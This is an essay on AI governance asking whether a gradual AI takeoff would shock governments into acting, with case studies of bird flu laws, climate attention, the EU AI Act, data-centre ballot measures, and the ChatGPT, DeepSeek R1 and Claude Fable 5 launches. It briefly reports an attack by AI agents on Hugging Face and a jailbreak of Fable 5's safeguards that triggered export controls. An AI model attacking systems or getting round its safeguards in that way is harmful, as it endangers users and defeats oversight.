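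The model so far leaves out overcorrection, which the theory also predicts. Suppose the government is alarmed when it notices the danger, and writes a law for a severity of 16 instead of 4. With slow growth, the law is more than three times as strict as it needs to be when it arrives, and the danger doesn't reach that severity for another seven years. With fast growth, the same law is only half as strong as necessary when it arrives.

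A delay does the most damage if there is a point of no return. If that point came at a severity of 16, the fast case would reach it in month 16, four months before the first law. The slow case would reach it in month 192, seven years after the first law. Both could be gradual takeoffs, so a takeoff doesn't have to be sudden to outrun a legislature. (Severity need not double whenever AI capabilities do, since the harm also depends on how people use the systems and what safeguards they have.)

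### What sets the date and the direction

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues argue that the threshold at which a problem forces a large policy change falls when officials are already dealing with a related issue and rises during a war or an economic crisis. They conclude that nobody can state a simple rule linking the severity of a problem to the government's response. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, found that economic crises made changes in social, environmental and morality policy more incremental. A recession during an AI takeoff might therefore delay a large change in AI policy, unless people blamed AI for the recession.

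Elections don't reliably predict when a large policy change will happen either. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones report in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* that more than half of the major US laws passed between 1947 and 1998 came without a change of party. This doesn't show that elections make no difference, because most years have no change of party.

A problem neglected for long enough might also cause a disaster that forces governments to address it. *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) used data on financial crises and on natural and technological disasters in seventy countries over sixty years. Countries where information flowed less freely, or where more people and institutions could veto a change, tended to have a greater risk of disaster. The paper is a preprint, and these countries may differ from others in ways that also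 affect their risk. But if neglected problems do cause disasters, smooth growth in AI capabilities could itself cause shocks, contrary to premise 2 of the political objection.

The toy model predicts that neglect will eventually end because it assumes officials keep comparing the danger with the level their policy can handle, so the gap grows until they act. But people judging the weather seem to compare it with recent years. If officials did the same with AI, and acted only when severity reached four times its average over the previous five years, they would respond to a danger that doubled every 4 months, because it would soon be about ten times that average. They would never respond to a danger that doubled every 48 months, because it would stay at about one and a half times the average however large it became. To act on the slower danger, they would need somebody to keep reminding them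 of the original baseline, which a regulator required to publish the same indicators every year could do.

The theory also doesn't predict that a large change will make people safer. The postwar enthusiasm for nuclear power was itself such a change, and it created the policy monopoly that later critics had to break. By the time public opinion turned against nuclear power, about twenty years later, the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily. A government that suddenly recognised the importance of AI might respond in the same way, by paying for rapid development and leaving safety to the companies developing it.

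## Can governments act without a disaster?

Punctuated equilibrium theory allows for large policy changes without a disaster, but usually only after long neglect. Cases in which a government acted before the harm arrived more directly challenge Premise 1, that governments make major policy mainly after shocks. In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), the political scientist Rob DeLeo examines the politics of such efforts in the United States on nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. He calls these anticipatory problems because people expect most of the harm to come later and worry now about the prospect of catastrophe. With no disaster to point to, anyone who wants action has to rely on indicators, such as case counts and projections.

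### Slow indicators and pandemic laws

DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, argues that how quickly indicators build up affects what governments do. The 2014 Ebola epidemic was more than 15 times as large as all earlier outbreaks combined, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was hundreds of times larger than the bird flu outbreaks before it. Both went straight onto the US agenda, but neither led to many new national laws or programmes, because policy entrepreneurs had too little time to prepare proposals and find allies.

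Congress passed several preparedness laws from 2004 to 2007, while bird flu was causing small outbreaks in Southeast Asia that never became a pandemic. One law put the health department in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies, and another protected makers of pandemic flu vaccines from lawsuits. According to DeLeo, the slow build-up gave people time to write proposals and form coalitions while fear of something worse kept growing.

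DeLeo claims that slow indicators are more likely than fast ones to lead to policy change once officials have noticed them, which is nearly the reverse of the political objection to gradual takeoff. But officials often ignore slow indicators altogether, as Congress largely did with the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. Suppose that officials notice 95% of fast-growing problems and pass a preparedness law for a tenth of those, but notice only 20% of slow-growing ones and pass a law for half of those. The overall chance of a law is then about 10% either way. DeLeo gives no such figures, so we can't tell from his cases which kind of problem is more likely to lead to a law overall.

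He suggests that indicators are likely to matter only if organised groups are ready to fight over them, and that it helps if people accept the numbers. Hardly anyone disputes a count of flu cases, whereas industry groups have contested global temperatures for decades. AI capability scores are more like temperatures, because researchers argue about what a test measures and a high score is not itself a harm in the way that a case of flu is.

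The bird flu case also involved more shocks than it appears to. Congress passed the two laws in December 2005 and December 2006, soon after Hurricane Katrina showed how poorly the federal government had prepared for emergencies, and a few years after the anthrax letters of 2001. Each human case of bird flu was also a small shock in itself, as well as an addition to the case count. And passing a preparedness law doesn't guarantee preparedness. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo told Murphy that legislators ask officials to avert threats but don't give them the money to prepare.

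### What moved attention to climate change?

Climate change allows a longer test. In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) used a vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series of figures from its own past values and those of the others. They tested whether changes in an indicator tended to come before changes in attention, after accounting for the effect of earlier attention. Their two indicators were atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration and the US Climate Extremes Index, which tracks unusual weather across the country. They also included high-profile international events and feedback from climate science.

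All three kinds of influence generally raised attention, though they could work differently in the press and in Congress. Indicators therefore seem to matter even after accounting for the effect of events. The events were also not disasters. High-profile international events in climate policy are mostly summits and treaty talks, which are announced in advance.

Attention to climate change jumped in the late 1980s rather than growing smoothly. Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, counted two congressional hearings on the subject in the 16 years to 1984. There were three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989, then about eight a year until 2006. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by only about 1% between 1987 and 1989, so it can help explain the long upward trend in attention but not this jump. The summer of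 1988 was unusually hot and dry in the United States, and that June a NASA scientist, James Hansen, told the Senate that global warming had begun.

Weather also seems to have influenced legislators later on. *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting* found that Americans searched for climate change online more often when their local weather was unusual, and that members of Congress were then more likely to take the environmental side in votes between 2004 and 2011. So part of what looks like a response to a slow trend may be a response to many small shocks. The Climate Extremes Index is ambiguous in the same way, because it is partly a count of such shocks.

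The hearings produced little binding policy. Vedlitz and colleagues classified 955 testimonies given between 1969 and 2006. About three-quarters recommended reducing climate change or adapting to it, and only 7% defended the status quo or opposed action. Congress responded to the first burst of attention with a 1990 law that coordinated research and required a national assessment every four years. It passed no law limiting carbon dioxide emissions in that period. Indicators helped keep the problem on the agenda for nearly two decades, but they did not overcome opposition to a costly solution.

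### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT and without any AI disaster to respond to. Much of the push came from a change of administration, which in Kingdon's terms opened a policy window. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking to become Commission president, promised to put forward legislation on AI within 100 days of taking office. Her Commission published only a white paper in that time, in February 2020, and the proposal followed fourteen months later.

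The European Commission could draw on existing work when it drafted rules for AI. Its expert group on AI began work in 2018 and published ethics guidelines in 2019. The EU also already required manufacturers to assess risky products, such as machinery and medical devices, before selling them, and the Commission adapted this system to software. The Commission had an institutional motive too. If each member state wrote its own AI rules, companies would face 27 sets of them, and preventing such fragmentation is one of the Commission's main jobs.

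Earlier scandals probably helped. Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data had made Europeans more suspicious of technology companies. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. But the resignation came after von der Leyen's promise and the white paper, so it can't have started the process.

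The case is only limited evidence against premise 1. A proposal only puts an issue on the agenda, and the EU did not adopt the law until 2024, after ChatGPT had led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models. The 2021 draft mostly sorted AI by its intended use, such as hiring, lending or policing. It covered more of the harms that were already visible than of those a general-purpose system might bring. The Commission is also unusually well placed to act early, because it drafts EU laws and its members don't stand for election to their posts.

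The AI Act and the bird flu laws show that governments can start major policy without a disaster in the same field, but not that this is common. A list of early actions has the same flaw as a list of laws that followed disasters, because both leave out the occasions when governments did nothing.

### Opposition to data centres

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. Opposition to data centres in the United States has grown without any single event to explain it. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, found that they blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in about the next three months. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that companies were also building far more, so there was more to oppose. In November 2025, a Democrat won a seat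 on Georgia's utility regulator. He said voters had raised data centres during the campaign almost as often as the cost of living.

A year later, on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data centre measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count as many as 47 measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with more than three-quarters of the vote. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. But many measures were milder than the headlines suggested, such as a cap on sites above 25 megawatts or a limit lasting 180 days.

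The ballot results exaggerate how united Americans are. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) puts the total at about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That total is well under 1% of the turnout in a typical midterm election. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they tended to appear where people were already organised. Polls are a better guide. An August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. A university poll described in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) put the figure at 55% in Ohio.

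State and federal politicians have begun to respond. The governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new connections of data centres to the power grid pending an energy audit, although the state had previously encouraged companies to build there, as Slade and colleagues report. In Congress, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several pending bills:

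- The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect other customers from costs that data centres cause. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, but still had to consider amendments and vote on final passage.
- The No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.
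- The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require them to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency.

The November 2026 votes came after a shock, the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face that July, but the blocked projects and the Georgia election came before it. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told the news outlet Capital B, in a story that Mother Jones republished, that people on the doorstep almost always brought up data centres and their utility bills.

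Electricity bills may explain much of the political response to data centres. They are an indicator that the households harmed by higher prices receive every month, in dollars. A data centre also has a fixed location, so the burden falls on a particular community, as it does with a focusing event. Each project needs permits, which often means a public hearing on a known date, so residents know when to turn up without a disaster to prompt them. They can also act through town councils and local ballots, where a simple majority may be enough and there are few of the vetoes that stop legislation in Congress.

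Nobody receives a monthly bill for the risk of losing control of AI, and no town council can vote on it. Measures against the local burden of data centres may also do little about that risk. A company refused permission in one county can build in the next, and a rule that protects households from higher electricity prices does not limit what a model can do. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, still combined the two causes by campaigning against local data centres and calling for a pause in AI development. A national moratorium on data centres might slow AI progress, but Winter and Bullock wrote in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) that one had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The local votes make that less certain, though by mid-November Congress had not passed even the milder bills.

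### Setting the trigger in advance

If AI's greatest dangers produce neither a disaster nor a monthly bill, a government could decide in advance what will count as a reason to act. Winter and Bullock propose a version of this in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Hiring experts, setting up secure ways to share information and drafting legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may start too late.

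One of the tools they suggest is the if-then rule, which imposes a duty only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law might say that once any model can break into a well-defended network without human help, its developer must pass an outside audit before releasing it. Legislators would settle the argument before the duty applied to anyone, and the rule would need no new political will when the condition was met. In the earlier toy model, when the danger doubled every 4 months, a law that took 12 months to pass was eight times too weak by the time it passed. An if-then rule designed for the severity at its threshold, and in force a month after the threshold was crossed, would be only about 1.2 times too weak. However, its drafters would have to design it for a danger they had not yet seen.

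Somebody also has to notice when the condition has been met. Winter and Bullock therefore want companies to report test results and security measures to the government, and to publish whatever isn't sensitive. They argue that the burden would be small, estimating that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned that rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, which suggests that even a small reporting requirement needs a firmer legal basis than one president's order.

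A third approach is standing authority, a power that officials already hold when they need it. Two of the proposals in Congress would create one, but with different triggers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so an official willing to make that judgement could act before any harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which would speed up the response to a disaster but not allow action before one.

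Fixed thresholds go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the true gap was smaller. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing power. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions, since amending a statute can take many months and may fail.

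### What happens when the threshold gets close?

Anyone who can update a threshold can also move it to avoid crossing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had not announced that its safeguards had fallen short, so this was not a clear case of moving a threshold just as it was being crossed. But a pause was always going to hurt the company most when rivals were close behind. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, which is a reason to put the trigger in a law that binds them all.

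Legislatures revise their own triggers too. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law requiring automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded a yearly target. It relaxed the targets in 1987, then replaced the system in 1990, when it faced cuts that few members were willing to accept. The trigger had given a slow problem a deadline, but when the deadline came, Congress could change the law instead of accepting the cuts.

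An AI law could make its rules harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by letting an agency lower a threshold but requiring a legislative vote to raise it. A company would then have to win a public argument to escape the rule, whereas Anthropic needed only to publish a new policy. But a threshold set too low by mistake would also be hard to correct, and Winter and Bullock favour flexible rules largely because they expect early regulators to make such mistakes.

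## Have AI product launches worked as focusing events?

Few governments have written triggers for AI into law, so officials mostly learn of new capabilities when the public does, through product launches. These launches are a test of premise 2, the claim that smooth growth in AI capabilities produces few shocks. If some launches shocked governments while capabilities were growing smoothly, the premise is at least too simple.

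### How smooth has progress been?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one capabilities index. In its data from September 2026, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, or one about every seven and a half weeks. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by six points in December 2024, but none of the later record-setters did so by much more than three. The closest thing to a sudden change came at the start of the period, when companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by only about 6 points a year.

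Results on a test called ARC-AGI-3 look very different. The test puts an AI system into simple games it has never seen, with no instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called a "step-function change". But the same model scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

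Part of the jump may come from the scoring formula. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the AI needs, squared. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets (1/10)², or 1%. If it halves its actions three times, its score goes to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. The score barely moves at first and then leaps, although each improvement is proportionally the same. But the formula may not explain the whole jump. ARC Prize also found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules, so understanding a game may really come all at once.

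The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI had already reported the effect of such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). News coverage then made the jump look bigger than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. Another company's model, Claude Opus 5, had reached about 30% in July.

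An index that combines many tests smooths out a jump in any one of them, so neither the index nor a single test simply shows the true shape of progress. Most people follow neither measure but do notice product releases. The releases with the largest political effects have not been those with the largest gains in measured capability.

### ChatGPT and the policy wave of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anybody talk to a language model for free. The technical advance was small, since the company had finished training the underlying series of models early that year and developers could already pay to use similar ones. The larger gain in capability came in March 2023 with GPT-4, which Epoch AI scores at 126, compared with 113 for a version of GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT. The policy wave of 2023 therefore followed both a product that made existing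 abilities visible and a much more capable model.

Legislators' attention to AI rose quickly in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in national legislative proceedings around the world that year, up from 1,247 in 2022, and 181 AI bills in the US Congress, up from 88. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023. *Capitol Hill hearings to take a closer look at guardrails* (Connecticut Public, 2023) reported that day that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was already working on rules he hoped would be comprehensive. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (Chamber of Progress, 2023) describes a tech-industry group's study of 28 congressional hearings on AI held that year. In October the House Energy and Commerce Committee began its own series of hearings, according to *Congress' Growing Focus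 on AI Policy* (Bryan and Hubbard, 2023).

AI was clearly on the agenda, but Congress did not pass the comprehensive law Schumer wanted. The main attempts at binding policy came from the European Union, the White House and California.

The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT came out. Member governments had drafted a section on general-purpose systems that left most of the details for later, and they adopted it as part of their negotiating position six days after the release. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much more specific duties. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for self-regulation, but negotiators agreed on binding rules that December. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a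 model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. ChatGPT seems to have strengthened and sped up a change that was under way, which is what Birkland now expects of focusing events.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Among other things, it used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can adopt or cancel one quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

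State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. ChatGPT had been out for almost three years by then, so its release can explain little about the law's timing.

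### DeepSeek R1 and the race with China

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

Epoch AI scores R1's capabilities at 140, three points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. R1 alarmed investors because a Chinese company had come so close to the leading American models, apparently at a much lower cost.

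President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Australia and Taiwan banned the company's products from government devices, and members of Congress proposed that the United States do the same. These measures applied to one Chinese company and did not restrain the development of powerful AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, wrote in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the race with China was "now the dominant congressional concern" on AI.

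It is hard to say how much of this shift came from DeepSeek. Trump returned to office the day R1 came out, and his revocation of Biden's order that day cannot have been a response to it. In the documents Schiff studied, US officials were already treating AI as a contest between countries before 2020. R1 gave a vivid example to those who wanted to compete harder, but many of them were about to take charge of AI policy anyway.

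### Claude Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release broadly and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure important software. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the model drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government officials.

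ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, describes what followed in Washington. In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House homeland security committee, and in June the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing. An executive order that month called for stronger cyber defences, and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, told other agencies to prioritise security fixes by risk. House Republicans later introduced four bills, one of which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, without regulatory power.

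CISA's order was binding, so it counts as adoption, but it regulated government departments, not AI developers. CISA may also have been responding to an indicator more than to the launch. Its reason was that AI was shortening the time between a fix's release and the first attacks on systems that had not installed it. Reports of newly found software flaws also spiked after Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

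The US government took its most forceful step in June, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

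*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which CNN learned Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge the danger. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and neither side explained what Anthropic had changed.

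Some observers doubted that the order was about safety. In February, after a dispute over military uses, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, which suggests its concerns were not limited to Anthropic.

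Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162.0 on the trend line for its release date. The index doesn't measure cyber skill separately, and Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the line. Still, the government had forced a company to withdraw a model whose overall ability was roughly on trend.

### How launches measure up

Birkland's criteria may not fit a product launch, because a launch is not an accident. The table gives rough judgements for the three launches.

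| Criterion | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncommon | Yes | Partly: model releases were common, but Chinese near-leaders were not | Partly: companies rarely withheld a model as too dangerous |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Slightly | Yes, to investors and the US lead | Yes, it revealed a risk of cyberattacks |
| Harm falls on a place or group | No | Yes, US technology companies | Partly, organisations with vulnerable software |
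| Officials and public learn together | Yes | Yes | Partly: outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account |

ChatGPT had the widest effect on AI policy, but it fits the harm criterion for a focusing event poorly. It got attention because millions of people could try it. A free product may do some of what a disaster does by giving ministers and voters the same experience at about the same time. But that experience was mostly enjoyable, and they learned little from it about the dangers that worried AI researchers.

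Another launch of the same kind would probably not repeat the effect. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on a different index but still ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2. If Birkland is right that frequent events stop focusing attention, a new record will rarely be enough by itself. Mythos stood out partly because its own developer said it was dangerous, and R1 because of where it came from.

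Fable 5 also fits the fifth criterion less well than most public launches do. The US and British governments helped test its safeguards in the weeks before release, so some officials knew more about it than the public did. They could have acted quietly before the launch, and it is unclear why the government acted only afterwards.

These launches are also a biased sample, because they all got a political response. A fairer test would start from all major releases. Of the thirteen models that set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, Fable 5 is the only one that the US government is known to have forced off the market, and the government acted after somebody found a jailbreak. Premise 2 is wrong if it means that smooth progress cannot shock governments. A weaker version still holds, which is that smooth progress produces many launches, few of them shock anyone, and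 the size of the shock depends little on the size of the advance.

### Why a launch can lead to promotion

Oil companies testified to Congress less often after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but AI companies have been eager to talk to legislators about their launches, because a launch is also an advertisement. At a private dinner in May 2023, Altman amused members of Congress by showing them how ChatGPT could write a speech for them, Gulf News reported. That spring, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that the industry should set the boundaries for AI because nobody in government could get them right.

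Victims can testify after a disaster, but the people with the most to say about a launch are often users who like the product and investors who profit from it. Anyone who warns about the product has to describe harms that have not happened yet. The same demonstration can therefore persuade one official that AI is dangerous and another that the country needs more of it. The side that already has power and knows what it wants is well placed to use the attention, as with the state gun laws passed after mass shootings.

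The 2023 hearings may be an example of this. According to Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, they began with faked audio clips and talk of a new federal agency, and ended with a focus on specific harms in separate industries. Many technology companies would prefer the second approach, so the group had a reason to stress the change. Legislators might also have learned enough by then to want narrower rules.

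People could argue for wider use even of Mythos, which Anthropic presented as dangerous, because a model that finds software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Fable 5, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The controls had also suited a government that thinks of AI mainly as a race, because they restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training a more powerful one.

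### Was the window after ChatGPT too small?

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, thinks people worried about advanced AI tried to do too much with the attention that followed ChatGPT. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the policy window was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". By December 2024, SB 1047 had failed, Biden's order was in danger, and the AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI.

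Leicht blames the timing. In 2023 the most dangerous capabilities did not exist yet, so campaigners had to describe speculative dangers. They lost credibility when some of these, such as AI help with making pathogens, looked less urgent than officials had been led to believe. Companies would bear the costs of regulation immediately, while hardly anyone would notice a benefit. The campaigns also created an organised opposition. In California, many critics of SB 1047 kept fighting it after its supporters had made large concessions, and Leicht expected them to be quicker and better prepared next time.

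He would have put more effort into government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which employ experts to test models. These bodies attracted less opposition than binding rules, and officials would trust their advice when the next policy window opened.

Some later events support him. Trump revoked the order within two months. The US institute survived, but it was not immune to politics either and lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025. Other events count against him. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, and California passed SB 53 despite lingering opposition from the fight over SB 1047. A failed bill can leave its supporters with a draft, allies and a clearer idea of what a governor will sign.

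Another explanation for the results of 2023 is that the window may have been large enough for anyone who had a bill ready. The EU had one halfway through its legislature when ChatGPT appeared, and it ended up with binding rules. In the United States, Schumer was still drafting in May 2023, and Wiener did not introduce SB 1047 until just over fourteen months after the launch. This compares only two political systems, and they differ in many other ways, including how much of the AI industry they have to lose. But the explanation fits Kingdon's view that proposals have to exist before the attention arrives. If it is right, the lesson is more about starting earlier than about asking for less.

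Leicht acknowledges that his advice depends on risks growing fairly smoothly. If they do, moderate harms will give campaigners better chances later, and they will lose little by waiting. If risks jump instead, the policy window after ChatGPT's launch might have been one of the few.

Waiting to legislate had a downside even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. When the US government decided in June 2026 that a model on the market was unsafe, it had no law written for that purpose and used export controls instead. Anthropic objected to the order but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Congress had not created such a process in the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release.

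## Can many small AI incidents replace one large shock?

Even if product launches rarely shock governments, the moderate accidents, frauds and near misses of a gradual takeoff might each add to the case for action until governments respond as they would to a disaster. Or people might get used to such incidents, so that the hundredth gets less attention than the first.

### Do repeated disasters add up?

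Most research on focusing events looks at one event at a time. In 2017 the political scientist Kristin O'Donovan studied "aggregate focusing events", the combined effect of a series of events on policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite her for the claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience with a problem accumulates. They add that the experience of neighbouring places can also contribute for a short time. O'Donovan's own conclusions are more cautious, and her evidence comes from natural disasters.

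Larger comparisons give less support to the idea that many small events can replace a large one. In the 85-country study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, countries with unusually many disasters did not improve their policies faster. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017. Communities adopted policies aimed at future disasters only after a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. In Republican-leaning communities, past experience of other unusual weather also mattered, so earlier events may have made a large one more likely to change policy without being able to replace it.

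Aviation security followed a similar course. Birkland found in 2004 that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had led officials to debate many security measures that they did not adopt, or adopted only in part. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress could take these ideas off the shelf. What had accumulated was a stock of proposals, and it took a much larger shock to put them to use. (Neither of the earlier events was small, since each killed more than 200 people.)

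### What a small accident can signal

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the damage an accident does is a poor guide to its social effects. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little stir outside their families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology, such as a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic called this the accident's signal potential.

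He based the argument on surveys in which people rated hazards on characteristics such as how voluntary, fatal or well understood they were. In one analysis of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, two factors accounted for most of the variation. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other was unknown risk, which was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Accidents had the most signal potential when the hazard scored high on both, as nuclear power did.

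Slovic's main example was Three Mile Island, which he thought had cost society more than any other accident in US history. He probably overstated the accident's effect, because the nuclear industry's decline had begun years earlier. But his argument is still the best reason to expect small AI incidents to matter, since AI is new and even its developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do.

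The same argument implies that the effect will fade. A chatbot inventing a legal case was surprising in 2023 but a familiar problem by 2026. If signal potential depends on unfamiliarity, the first incident of a new kind should matter more than the tenth of an old kind. A gradual takeoff would then continue to produce signals only as long as it caused new kinds of failure.

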